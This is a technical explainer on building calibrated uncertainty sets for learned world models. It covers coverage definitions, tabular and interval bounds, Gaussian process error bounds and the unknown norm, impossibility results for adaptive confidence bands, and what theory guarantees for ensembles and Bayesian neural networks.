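# Calibrated uncertainty sets for neural network world models

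## What an uncertainty set for a world model is and what it must guarantee

A world model, also called a dynamics model, is a learned model that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Robots, driving systems and game-playing programs use world models to compare actions before taking one. Every world model makes errors. An uncertainty set bounds these errors by replacing the single prediction with a collection of possibilities that should include the truth at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time. Most recent world models are neural networks, whose errors are hard to analyse mathematically, so it is hard to prove that a set achieves its stated rate.

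### World models, kernels and rollouts

The state s of a motorised cart on a straight track is a pair of numbers, its position and velocity. A controller picks an action a, the force of the motor, ten times a second. The wheels slip a little and the track is uneven, so the same action from the same state does not always lead to the same next state. The true behaviour of the cart is therefore a transition kernel P, which assigns to each state and action a probability distribution P(· | s, a) over next states. The rule that picks the actions is a policy. States, actions, a kernel and a reward for each step form a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys these processes for the case where nobody knows the kernel exactly.

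A world model is an estimate of P from logged data. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), it differs from other predictors in that it responds to actions, can run for many steps on its own outputs, and makes predictions that feed into decisions. Running the model on its own outputs produces a rollout. The policy picks an action in state s₀, the model predicts s₁, the policy picks an action for s₁, and so on up to s_H, where H is the horizon. With H = 20, the rollout covers two seconds of the cart's future. An error in the first predicted velocity becomes part of the input to the second prediction, so errors can build up. A policy optimised inside an inaccurate model can also exploit the inaccuracies, a problem that *World Models* discusses as model bias.

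### Two sources of uncertainty

The slip of the wheels is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the system itself, and no amount of driving removes it. Suppose the log also contains no fast driving near the right-hand end of the track. The cart's behavior there is then uncertain because data is missing. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more driving at that end would reduce it. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds that a single probability distribution can express aleatoric uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty needs something more general, such as a set of distributions.

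This matters for the most common kind of probabilistic network, which outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that training often commits such a predictor to one hypothesis, which ignores epistemic uncertainty. The variance it outputs for the unexplored end of the track may be an extrapolation from the middle. Even a large variance would be ambiguous, since it could mean a bumpy stretch that the cart has crossed a thousand times or a stretch it has never crossed.

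### Model sets and prediction sets

A model set is a set of candidate dynamics that should contain the true function or the true kernel. When its members are probability distributions, it is also called a credal set, which *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) defines as a closed and convex set of distributions over a finite space. A credal set gives each event a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) describes the randomness within each member as aleatoric uncertainty and the extent of the set as epistemic uncertainty.

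A prediction set is a set of outcomes that should contain the state that actually occurs. It differs from a model set, which is a set of probability distributions that should contain the true one. Suppose we flip a fair coin n times. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true probability of heads within √(ln 20 / 2n) of the observed frequency, with probability at least 90%. That margin is 0.12 after 100 flips and 0.012 after 10,000. With more data, the model set shrinks towards the single distribution (1/2, 1/2), where it is both correct and as small as possible. The prediction set does not shrink, however many flips we observe, because each face turns up only half the time and a fixed set with 90% coverage must contain both.

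A prediction set can also be small while the underlying probability is still poorly known. For a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, {heads} is a valid 90% prediction set, but after 20 flips the same bound still leaves a margin of 0.27 on the probability of heads.

A planner that confuses the two can be too cautious. Suppose a plan depends on a thousand flips of the fair coin. The prediction set for each flip includes tails, so a planner that guards against every outcome in every set must prepare for a thousand tails in a row. A planner that uses the model set can calculate that the probability of this is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

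A good model set can be turned into a prediction set by choosing a set of outcomes with total probability at least 1 − α under every model in the model set. If the model set contains the truth with probability 1 − δ, the prediction set covers the next state with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − α). Conversely, a prediction set yields only a very loose model set. If the prediction set has 90% coverage at some state and action, the true distribution there is one of those that place at least 90% of their mass on it, and more data does not narrow these down to a single distribution.

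Every coin flip repeats the same experiment, but the cart almost never returns to exactly the same position and velocity. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove a limit that applies when inputs vary continuously. If a method's intervals for the true average outcome at each input are valid for every possible distribution, they must also cover the noisy outcomes themselves at the same rate. For noisy outcomes in a bounded range, the expected width of these intervals has a floor that does not depend on the amount of data, because no finite data set can distinguish a smooth curve with noise from a jagged curve without noise. A model set for the cart can therefore shrink like the coin's only under some assumption, such as smoothness of the dynamics.

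### Four kinds of coverage

Coverage is the probability that a set contains what it is meant to contain. Interpreting this probability requires specifying which quantities are random. In the table below, capital letters stand for random quantities and lowercase letters for fixed ones. S′ is the next state, C is a prediction set, and M is a model set. C and M are random because they depend on random data.

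| Coverage | Statement | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Pr(S′ ∈ C(S, A)) ≥ 1 − α | data, state, action, next state |
| Conditional | Pr(S′ ∈ C(s, a) given S = s, A = a) ≥ 1 − α, for each s and a | data, next state |
| Trajectory | Pr(S_t ∈ C_t for all t = 1, …, H) ≥ 1 − α | data, starting state, and every action and state of the run |
| Uniform, for a model set | Pr(P(· given s, a) ∈ M(s, a) for all s and a) ≥ 1 − δ | data only |

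Marginal coverage is an average over the cases the model is used on. If 95% of the cart's driving is slow, sets that always contain the true outcome at low speed and never do at high speed have 95% marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they cover enough older patients to keep the average at 95%. The average is also taken over data sets, so an unlucky batch of data can leave one cart with poor coverage for its whole working life.

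Conditional coverage rules out the bad group, but any method that guarantees it for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that recur with positive probability. Barber and colleagues restate this known result. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes how research has turned to weaker versions of the requirement.

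Trajectory coverage requires every step of a run to stay inside its set, which is much stronger than good coverage at each step. If each step independently has a 5% chance of falling outside its set, all twenty steps stay inside with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Trajectory coverage is also specific to a policy, because the policy determines where the cart goes.

Uniform coverage means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the model set is correct for all states s and actions a at once. Pointwise coverage bounds the probability of error only for each state-action pair separately, which is too weak for a planner that searches. If each of 1,000 pairs has a 5% chance of a wrong set, the expected number of wrong sets is 50. Search favours actions with high predicted value, and some of those values will be high only because the set is wrong.

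### Exchangeability and shift

Marginal guarantees usually rest on exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the data Z₁, …, Z_n has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but dependent variables can be too. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary variables that take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, even though knowing one changes the probabilities for the other.

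The states in a single run of the cart are not exchangeable in general, because each state depends on the one before. Whole runs are exchangeable if each starts afresh in the same way and follows the same policy. Shuffling the log makes its transitions exchangeable with one another, so a random held-out portion can give reassuring results, but shuffling does not make future runs resemble the log.

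Tomorrow's run can differ in two ways. A policy that drives faster changes which states and actions occur but leaves P unchanged. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and it can be corrected if we know how much more or less often each input now occurs. Icing the track or loading the cart with bricks changes P itself. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that conditional coverage protects against any shift in inputs, since a set that has the required coverage at every input also has it for any mixture of inputs. It does not protect against changes in P. The distinction also depends on the state including everything that affects how the cart moves. If the motor weakens as it heats up and the state omits temperature, a policy that drives harder changes the apparent dynamics too.

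World models routinely face policy-induced shift, the change in inputs that a new policy brings. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* that developers usually measure uncertainty on held-out data from the training distribution, whereas the controller steers towards the states where the model predicted good results.

### Ranking, calibration and guarantee

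People call a model's uncertainty "good" if it has any of three properties, none of which implies the others. Ranking means that the model's uncertainty is higher where its errors are larger. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A finite-sample guarantee is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, a procedure's coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of data points.

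Suppose the cart spends half its time on a smooth stretch, where position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and half on a rough stretch, where the standard deviation is 30 mm. A network that predicts standard deviations of 1 mm and 3 mm ranks the stretches correctly, but its 90% intervals contain the true position only about 13% of the time. A constant margin of ±39 mm covers just over 90% of steps overall but doesn't rank the stretches. It covers nearly every step on the smooth stretch and about 81% on the rough one.

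Calibration is a weak guarantee even without such mixtures. For a yes-or-no outcome, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if the event happens in 20% of the cases where it outputs 20%, and likewise for every other value. A predictor that always outputs the overall frequency is therefore perfectly calibrated, as Angelopoulos and colleagues observe, but it can't tell cases apart. The usual way to measure calibration groups predictions into bins, which can hide large errors. Their book gives an example of a predictor whose two-bin error is close to zero while its true calibration error is 1/2.

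Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to choose the size of its uncertainty sets. If the data are exchangeable, it guarantees marginal coverage however poor the model is, though a poor model makes the sets large, possibly infinite. This guarantee applies to future samples only as far as its assumptions hold, while a low calibration error on a test set describes one model on one sample.

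### Planning and proof

Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, holds that predictive accuracy alone is no evidence of safety, because errors in the dynamics can pass into unsafe decisions. Robust planning deals with this by choosing the policy with the best worst case over a model set. In the version that Suilen and colleagues present, the value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + min over Q in M(s, a) of Σ Q(s′) V(s′) },

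where R is the reward and the sum runs over next states. Say a hard push takes the cart to a goal worth 10 with estimated probability 0.95 and otherwise into a wall worth 0, while a gentle push earns 9 for certain. The estimate favours the hard push, at 9.5. If the model set allows any probability from 0.85 to 1, the hard push has a worst case of 8.5 and the gentle one wins. The 8.5 is a lower bound only if the set contains the truth. If the real probability is 0.7, the hard push is worth 7.

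The shape of the set matters as well as its coverage. Computation is easiest when the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case at one state and action does not restrict the worst case at another. For convex sets and discounted rewards, evaluating a policy then takes polynomial time, but it is NP-hard without any such independence. Rectangular sets are somewhat unrealistic because they leave out connections between states, such as a slippery track being slippery in many states at once.

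Whether the model set contains the real kernel matters even more when the model is used for formal verification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems supply a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, which should, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible effects. The model should also cover Knightian uncertainty, the kind for which no one can state probabilities. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) likewise calls for learned world models that are open to formal analysis. A proof that the cart never hits the wall under any kernel in the model set guarantees nothing about the real cart if the real kernel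 lies outside the set.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough by arguing that a guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is valid if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε given no errors at earlier steps. If ε limits only the overall error rate at each step, the safe bound is 1 − nε. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the first bound is 37% and the second is zero.

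## Theorems for tabular and kernel models

Theorems guarantee uniform coverage from a finite amount of data for two older kinds of world model, tabular and kernel models. A tabular model estimates the next-state distribution separately for each state and action. A kernel model shares information between similar inputs, with similarity defined by a function called a kernel (unrelated to the transition kernel). These guarantees are the standard for judging neural networks, but they have their own data requirements and assumptions.

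### Tabular models

Divide the cart's states into cells, and suppose that a push from one cell can end in any of S = 10 cells. After n visits to one state-action pair, the estimate p̂ of the true distribution p is the share of visits that ended in each cell. Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 how far off this estimate can be. Their bound, as *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) restates it, is

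Pr(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ e) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−ne²/2),

where the L1 distance ‖p̂ − p‖₁ adds up the absolute errors over all next states.

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound. An event is a subset of the next states, such as "the cart ends in cell 3, 4 or 7". The L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which p̂ overstates the probability of any event, so if the L1 error is at least e, p̂ overstates the probability of some event by at least e/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, an overstatement that large has probability at most exp(−ne²/2) for any single event. There are 2^S events, but p̂ is always exact for the empty event and the certain one. Summing the Hoeffding bound over the other 2^S − 2 events gives the result.

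For e = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05. That gives n = 200 × ln(1,022/0.05), or about 1,985 visits to a single state-action pair. After that many visits, the probability of an event is still uncertain by 5 percentage points either way. Halving e takes four times as many visits, about 7,940. With 100 next states instead of 10, reaching e = 0.1 takes about 14,460 visits.

A planner needs the bound to hold at every state-action pair simultaneously. With 1,000 pairs, each can be allowed a thousandth of the 5% failure probability, which raises the requirement to about 3,370 visits per pair, or 3.4 million transitions in total. The extra confidence requires relatively few additional visits, because the number of visits grows only logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks. The total is large mainly because the model must learn each pair from scratch.

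The number of visits can depend on the outcomes observed. A learner that gives up on a push after a few bad outcomes stops with an estimate that is too pessimistic. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) handles this by treating the outcomes for each pair as a list drawn in advance, with the nth visit revealing the nth outcome. The policy affects when the next outcome is revealed but not what it is, so a bound that holds for all n simultaneously also holds for whatever n the policy produces. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) uses such a bound. After 1,985 visits its radius is about 0.118, compared with 0.1 for a count fixed in advance. For a pair with no visits, the 2026 paper sets the radius to 2, which admits every distribution.

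These theorems hold for any true probabilities, provided that the list of next states is complete and the outcomes at each state-action pair are independent draws from one distribution. A cart on a grid meets the second condition only roughly, because positions within a cell have slightly different outcomes.

### Interval models

Another approach bounds each transition probability separately. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares ways to do this for statistical model checking, which verifies a system's properties from sampled runs. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for the coin, gives the interval p̂ ± √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every value of p for which a count at least as high as the observed one and a count at least as low each have probability at least δ/2. Both intervals have coverage of at least 1 − δ for every p and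 every n. Some popular intervals lack this guarantee. For example, the standard Wilson score interval reaches its stated coverage only on average over different values of p.

In the example with ten next states, each of the ten intervals gets a failure budget of 0.5%. After 1,985 visits, Hoeffding's margin is 0.039. If one of the next states is a crash that has never occurred, the upper bound on its probability is 3.9% with Hoeffding's inequality but only 0.3% with Clopper-Pearson.

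Attaching such intervals to the transitions produces an interval Markov decision process, in which each probability can take any value in its interval as long as the probabilities at each state-action pair sum to one. Solving it for the worst case, with the robust recursion from the previous section, gives a lower bound on the true value, and solving it for the best case gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. If a policy can keep moving among a group of states indefinitely, the exact probabilities inside the group do not affect its best chance of eventually reaching a goal, so they do not need to be estimated. By skipping such unnecessary estimates and using better intervals, Meggendorfer and colleagues cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

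Neither shape of set is always better. The L1 ball of radius 0.1 limits the error in any single next state's probability to 0.05, which is looser than the separate margins of 0.039. But those ten margins can add up, so the probability of landing in a group of five cells could be off by as much as 0.19, compared with 0.05 for the ball.

Both approaches scale badly with the number of states because data from one cell provides no information about its neighbours. A grid of 100 positions, 100 velocities and 3 pushes has 30,000 state-action pairs. A drone with twelve state variables, each divided into only ten cells, has a trillion states, not counting actions.

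### Gaussian process regression

Let x stand for the cart's position, velocity and motor force together, and let f(x) be its average velocity one step later. Each logged step provides a noisy measurement y of f(x). Gaussian process regression treats f as a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. After t measurements, the updated mean and variance are

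μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹k_t(x).

Here K_t contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k_t(x) contains those between the measured inputs and x, y_t lists the measurements, and λ is the noise variance the model assumes. After one measurement with λ = 0.01, the standard deviation σ is 0.10 at the measured input and 0.99 two length scales away, so σ is large where the model lacks data. However, the formula for σ does not include the measured values, so if f is much rougher than the kernel implies, σ will not reflect this unless someone changes the kernel.

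An interval such as μ ± 2σ has Bayesian coverage, meaning that it is right on average over functions drawn from the assumed distribution. A real cart has one fixed f. For a fixed f, a safety argument needs a statement of the form

Pr(|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for all x and all t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved this in 2017 for

β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f, which measures how complex f is. Each kernel k has its own reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains weighted sums of bumps k(·, c) centred on different points c, and the limits of such sums. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains the norm by splitting the kernel into basic waves φ_j with weights v_j. If f = Σ w_j φ_j, the squared norm is Σ w_j²/v_j. The weights of the rapid waves are tiny, so even a little rapid variation in f makes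 the norm large. The norm also limits how fast f can change. With a squared exponential kernel and a norm of 10, f can change by at most about 1 over a tenth of a length scale.

The other terms deal with noise. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The maximum information gain γ_t is the most information about f that any t measurements could provide under the Gaussian process model. It equals ½ ln det(I + K_t/λ) for the most informative choice of inputs, and it grows with t. The permitted probability of failure is δ, which again enters only through a logarithm.

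### Why the kernel bound holds at every input

The tabular proof divides its allowed failure probability among the state-action pairs, which is impossible when there are infinitely many inputs. The kernel proof has to bound the probability of only one event, that the accumulated noise is too large. Any function in the RKHS is linear in a possibly infinite list of features of x, so the error f(x) − μ_t(x) is the inner product of these features and the error in the coefficients. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the size of this product by σ_t(x) times a factor that depends only on B and the noise so far, not on x. If the accumulated noise is small enough, the bound therefore holds at all inputs simultaneously.

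The inputs can also depend on earlier outcomes. At each step, the noise has mean zero given everything that has happened, including the policy's choice of input. From the noise, the proof constructs a quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative, and is never expected to grow. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however the policy chooses the inputs. The bound therefore holds under policy-induced shift. When a new policy drives the cart into unfamiliar states, σ_t is large there and the intervals are wide, but they remain valid as long as f has not changed.

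The maximum information gain is hard to compute and often makes the bound too loose to use. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replace it with a quantity calculated from the inputs in the actual data set. A slightly sharper version, which follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis, is

β_t = B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

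Fiedler and colleagues tested their own version of the bound on 50 random functions with known norms, using 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy points for each function. With a squared exponential kernel, the factor β averaged 4.20 for δ = 0.1 and 4.88 for δ = 0.0001. These values are not far above the 2 to 4 that engineers often pick by hand. The bound is still conservative, because the true function never left its band, even at δ = 0.1, where the theorem allows failures in 10% of data sets.

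The result depends on the kernel being right. When the true functions had a length scale of 0.2 and the model assumed 0.5, between 2 and 13 of the 50 functions left the band more often than δ permits, depending on δ. Assuming too short a length scale is safe but widens the band. The 2021 paper also proves a bound that allows for a wrong kernel, but its average width was about 95, for functions whose values lie between −2 and 2. Engineers usually estimate the length scale from the same data, which the theorem does not cover.

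*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler et al., 2025) applies the kernel bound to a complete world model. The method fits one Gaussian process to each state variable and divides δ among them. The model set contains every function that stays within the bands at all states and actions. The controller carries out only plans that are safe for every function in the set and end in a region already known to be safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe throughout without needing a reset, and the model reaches a chosen accuracy in finite time. The set covers only the average next state, so the method also assumes a known limit on the noise. Safety over several steps depends on carrying the set forward in time, which a later section covers.

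### The unknown norm

All of these kernel guarantees require a value for B, which no measurement provides. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) observe in their review, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, that the bounds depend on quantities that are usually unknown and that engineers typically choose β by rule of thumb. Two newer theorems relax other conditions but still take a bound on the norm as given. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) allows more kinds of noise, and *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) handles functions with several outputs. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (August 2026) still lists tighter certified bounds on the norm as an open problem.

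Fiedler and colleagues (2021) hoped that domain knowledge could supply the norm bound B and left the method for future work. But *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. Some give only lower bounds and need exact values of f. Others express the norm through frequencies, which helps intuition but does not let an engineer work out B from, say, a cart's mass and top speed. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that engineers cannot at present bound the norm reliably from established knowledge. Neither paper proves that this is impossible, but the 2026 papers have not overturned the conclusion.

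The 2024 paper also measures the effect of a wrong B on SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the maximum of an unknown function and is designed never to test an input whose value is below a safety threshold. SafeOpt uses the lower edge of the kernel band and a limit on the function's slope to decide which inputs are safe. Each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times on each of 100 generated functions with a norm of exactly 10, with δ = 0.01.

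| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, a common rule of thumb | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| B = 2.5, too small | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
| B = 10, correct | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| B = 20, too large | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| Slope and noise limits only | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

With B = 2.5, the average failure rate is below the permitted 1%, so a test that pooled all the functions would have passed it. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to each function, and the rate on one of them was 13%. A large safety margin is not a solution either, because it widens the bands, and runs cannot begin to explore when the bands are too wide. This happened in 30% of runs at the correct norm and in two thirds at twice that norm.

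### Replacing the norm with other assumptions

The last row of the table describes LoSBO, the alternative algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It assumes that the slope of f is at most a known number L, called a Lipschitz constant, and that the noise is never larger than a known E. One measurement y at x then confines f(x′) to within E + L·d(x, x′) of y, where d is the distance between the inputs. If both bounds are correct, the safety guarantee is certain, so it needs no δ. An engineer can interpret a limit on the slope and may be able to derive it from physics or a detailed simulation.

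LoSBO needs an upper limit E on the noise, which normal noise does not have. It also certifies safety from each measurement separately, so repeated measurements do not average the noise away. It has no guarantee of exploring properly, although it did well in the tests. The L used in those tests came from evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which no real user could do. Estimating L on a real machine takes experiments that must already be safe. For some systems, no finite L exists. For example, the cart's velocity reverses when it hits a wall, so a tiny change in position can reverse the next velocity.

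The amount of data required is also a problem in high dimensions. Suppose L = 1, every input variable runs from 0 to 1, and each input should have a measurement within 0.1 in every variable. The cart, with three input variables, needs 5³ = 125 measurements. A drone with twelve state variables and four motors needs 5¹⁶, or about 150 billion.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) instead estimate B from data. They generate many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, calculate the norm of each, and take a value near the top of the range as their estimate. They prove that the resulting bands contain f with high probability, and they used the method to tune a controller on a real inverted pendulum. The proof assumes that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution.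 This assumption cannot be tested. The true function comes from a physical system, and nothing ensures that it resembles the random functions.

### Why data alone cannot supply the missing number

Statisticians have known since the 1990s that this difficulty is fundamental. They call a confidence band honest if it has its stated coverage for every function in a given class, and adaptive if it is narrow for smooth functions and wide for rough ones without anyone having to specify the smoothness in advance. A band with both properties would solve the problem of the unknown norm, but in general none exists.

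An honest band must be wide enough to include any bump that the measurements could miss. Suppose the cart's true response to a push is the same everywhere along a track of length 1, and n measurements with noise of size 1 are spread evenly along it. A second function is identical except for a bump of height h and width w. About nw measurements fall on the bump, and they can reveal it only if h²nw is well above 1. If the slope can be as large as M, a bump of width w can be about Mw high, so bumps of height up to roughly (M/n)^(1/3) can go undetected. The band must therefore allow for a bump of this height at every position, even when the true function is flat. If M is unknown and could be arbitrarily large, the band cannot shrink at all.

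*On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Low, 1997) proved a result of this kind for probability densities. *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands* (Patschkowski and Rohde, 2016) summarises it as showing that honest intervals of variable length cannot be narrower on average than fixed-length intervals designed for the roughest function under consideration. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* extends the result to regression, the setting of a learned dynamics model. *Adaptive confidence intervals for regression functions under shape constraints* (2013) gives the best possible length as proportional to M^(1/(1+2s)) n^(−s/(1+2s)), where s is roughly the number of derivatives that the function has. For s = 1 this matches the bump calculation. Ignoring constants, with M = 1, a length of 0.01 requires a million measurements if s = 1 and 100,000 if s = 2. An engineer can rely on the smaller number only if s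 = 2 is known, not just suspected.

*Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) calls a function deceptive if it looks smoother in the data than it really is. Some methods avoid the impossibility by assuming that the function is not deceptive. One such assumption is self-similarity, which requires the function to be about as rough at fine scales as at coarse ones. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012) removes the functions that are too hard to distinguish from smoother ones, which leaves a gap between the smoother functions and the remaining rougher ones. *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) proves that, for functions above a minimum smoothness, adaptive honest bands need a gap of about this size. Low's paper notes that certain restrictions on shape also help. For a cart, it may be reasonable to assume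 that drag always increases with speed, and a rule like this is easier to defend than a value for B. *Adaptive Confidence Bands* instead uses a weaker definition of coverage. Its bands adapt only under this definition, but they still allow precise conclusions about the main features of the function.

In these results B, like M, limits how large a bump can go undetected between measurements, and a better estimator cannot remove the need for it. Safe control with any learned model also requires an assumption of this kind. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) states that safe learning is impossible without further assumptions. It assumes a well-calibrated model, meaning that some β gives the band uniform coverage at all times. Its safety argument then applies to any such model, including a neural network.

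Gaussian processes satisfy this assumption by theorem once B is known. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) adopts the same definition for Bayesian neural networks and points to recalibration methods that perform well in practice. Good performance on held-out data is much weaker than a band that holds at every input, because the held-out data can miss the same bump in the true dynamics that the training data missed. A network can match the kernel guarantee only under some restriction on the true dynamics that serves the same purpose as B. Such a restriction might come from the theory of very wide networks, which behave like kernel models.

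## What theory says about ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

Deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks are the two most common ways to put an uncertainty set around a neural network's predictions. Both use many networks that fit the data and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Their known coverage theorems hold either as the amount of data goes to infinity or on average over an assumed distribution of possible true systems. For networks of ordinary width, no known theorem matches the guarantee for kernel methods, which provides uniform coverage for one fixed system from a finite log.

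### How an ensemble forms a set

World models usually use a probabilistic ensemble. Each member network takes a state and an action and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each state variable. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the observed next states under a normal distribution, which for one variable is

½ ln σ²(s, a) + (s′ − μ(s, a))² / (2σ²(s, a)) + constant.

The second term penalises errors more heavily where the predicted variance is small, and the first term stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. Where data are plentiful, σ² ends up close to the typical squared error, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of the members' means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

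The members of a standard ensemble differ only in their random initial weights and the random batches of data used at each training step. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) trains its ensemble this way. The set for the average next state is often the mean of the members' predictions plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Luo and Ma instead use the list of the members' predicted means as the confidence region, and call it a coarse approximation. Read literally, this region would contain only five predicted velocities for the cart, and would almost never include its exact next velocity.

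### How a Bayesian neural network forms a set

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights w. The prior p(w) describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and the likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the data D for given weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w). The prediction averages over the posterior:

p(s′ | s, a, D) = ∫ p(s′ | s, a, w) p(w | D) dw.

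A 95% credible set is any set that holds 95% of the posterior probability. To build one for the cart's average next velocity, we could draw 1,000 networks from the posterior and keep the range of the middle 950 predictions.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a realistic network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples weights by simulating a particle whose potential energy is lower where the weights are more probable. The distribution of its samples approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough. Variational inference is faster and picks the closest match to the posterior from a simple family, usually independent normal distributions for the weights.

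### Credible sets and confidence sets

A confidence set has its stated coverage for every possible truth, whereas a credible set, such as the Gaussian process interval μ ± 2σ, has it only on average over the prior. If the true weights are drawn from the prior and the data from the likelihood, then given any resulting dataset, a 95% credible set contains the true weights with 95% posterior probability. It therefore contains them in 95% of all such draws. This holds for any amount of data, but only if the engineer's prior matches the distribution that the true weights come from.

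Suppose the cart drifts by an unknown θ millimetres per step. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each measurement of the drift has normal noise with standard deviation 1. After one measurement y, the 95% credible interval is y/2 ± 1.39. This interval contains θ 99% of the time if θ is 0, 78% if θ is 2, and 41% if θ is 3. Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 95%. *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR* (2025) proves that average coverage is also correct in large samples for linear models with many inputs, provided the prior matches the distribution that generated the true coefficients.

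More data can make up for a poor prior. After 100 measurements, the interval covers θ = 3 about 94% of the time. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) summarises the general result, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. If the model is correct and regular enough, credible and confidence sets coincide as data accumulate. The amount of data required grows quickly with the number of parameters. The proof in *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025), for a posterior that is updated batch by batch, needs far more data points than the cube of the number of parameters, which is 125 million for a model with 500 parameters. Neural networks also break the usual regularity conditions, because swapping two hidden neurons changes the weights without changing the function.

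Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, proved coverage for a simplified Bayesian network. They train a network on half of the data, discard its last layer, and use the other half to compute a posterior for new last-layer weights. The credible set is a ball of functions around an estimate such as the posterior mean. As n grows, the ball contains the true function with the required probability if its radius is multiplied by a constant times (ln n)³. For n = 50,000, (ln n)³ is about 1,270. The proof also assumes that we know the true function's smoothness and a bound on its size, which play the same role as B in the kernel theorems. The ball limits only the average squared error over all inputs, so it permits a large error in a small region that a planner might seek out.

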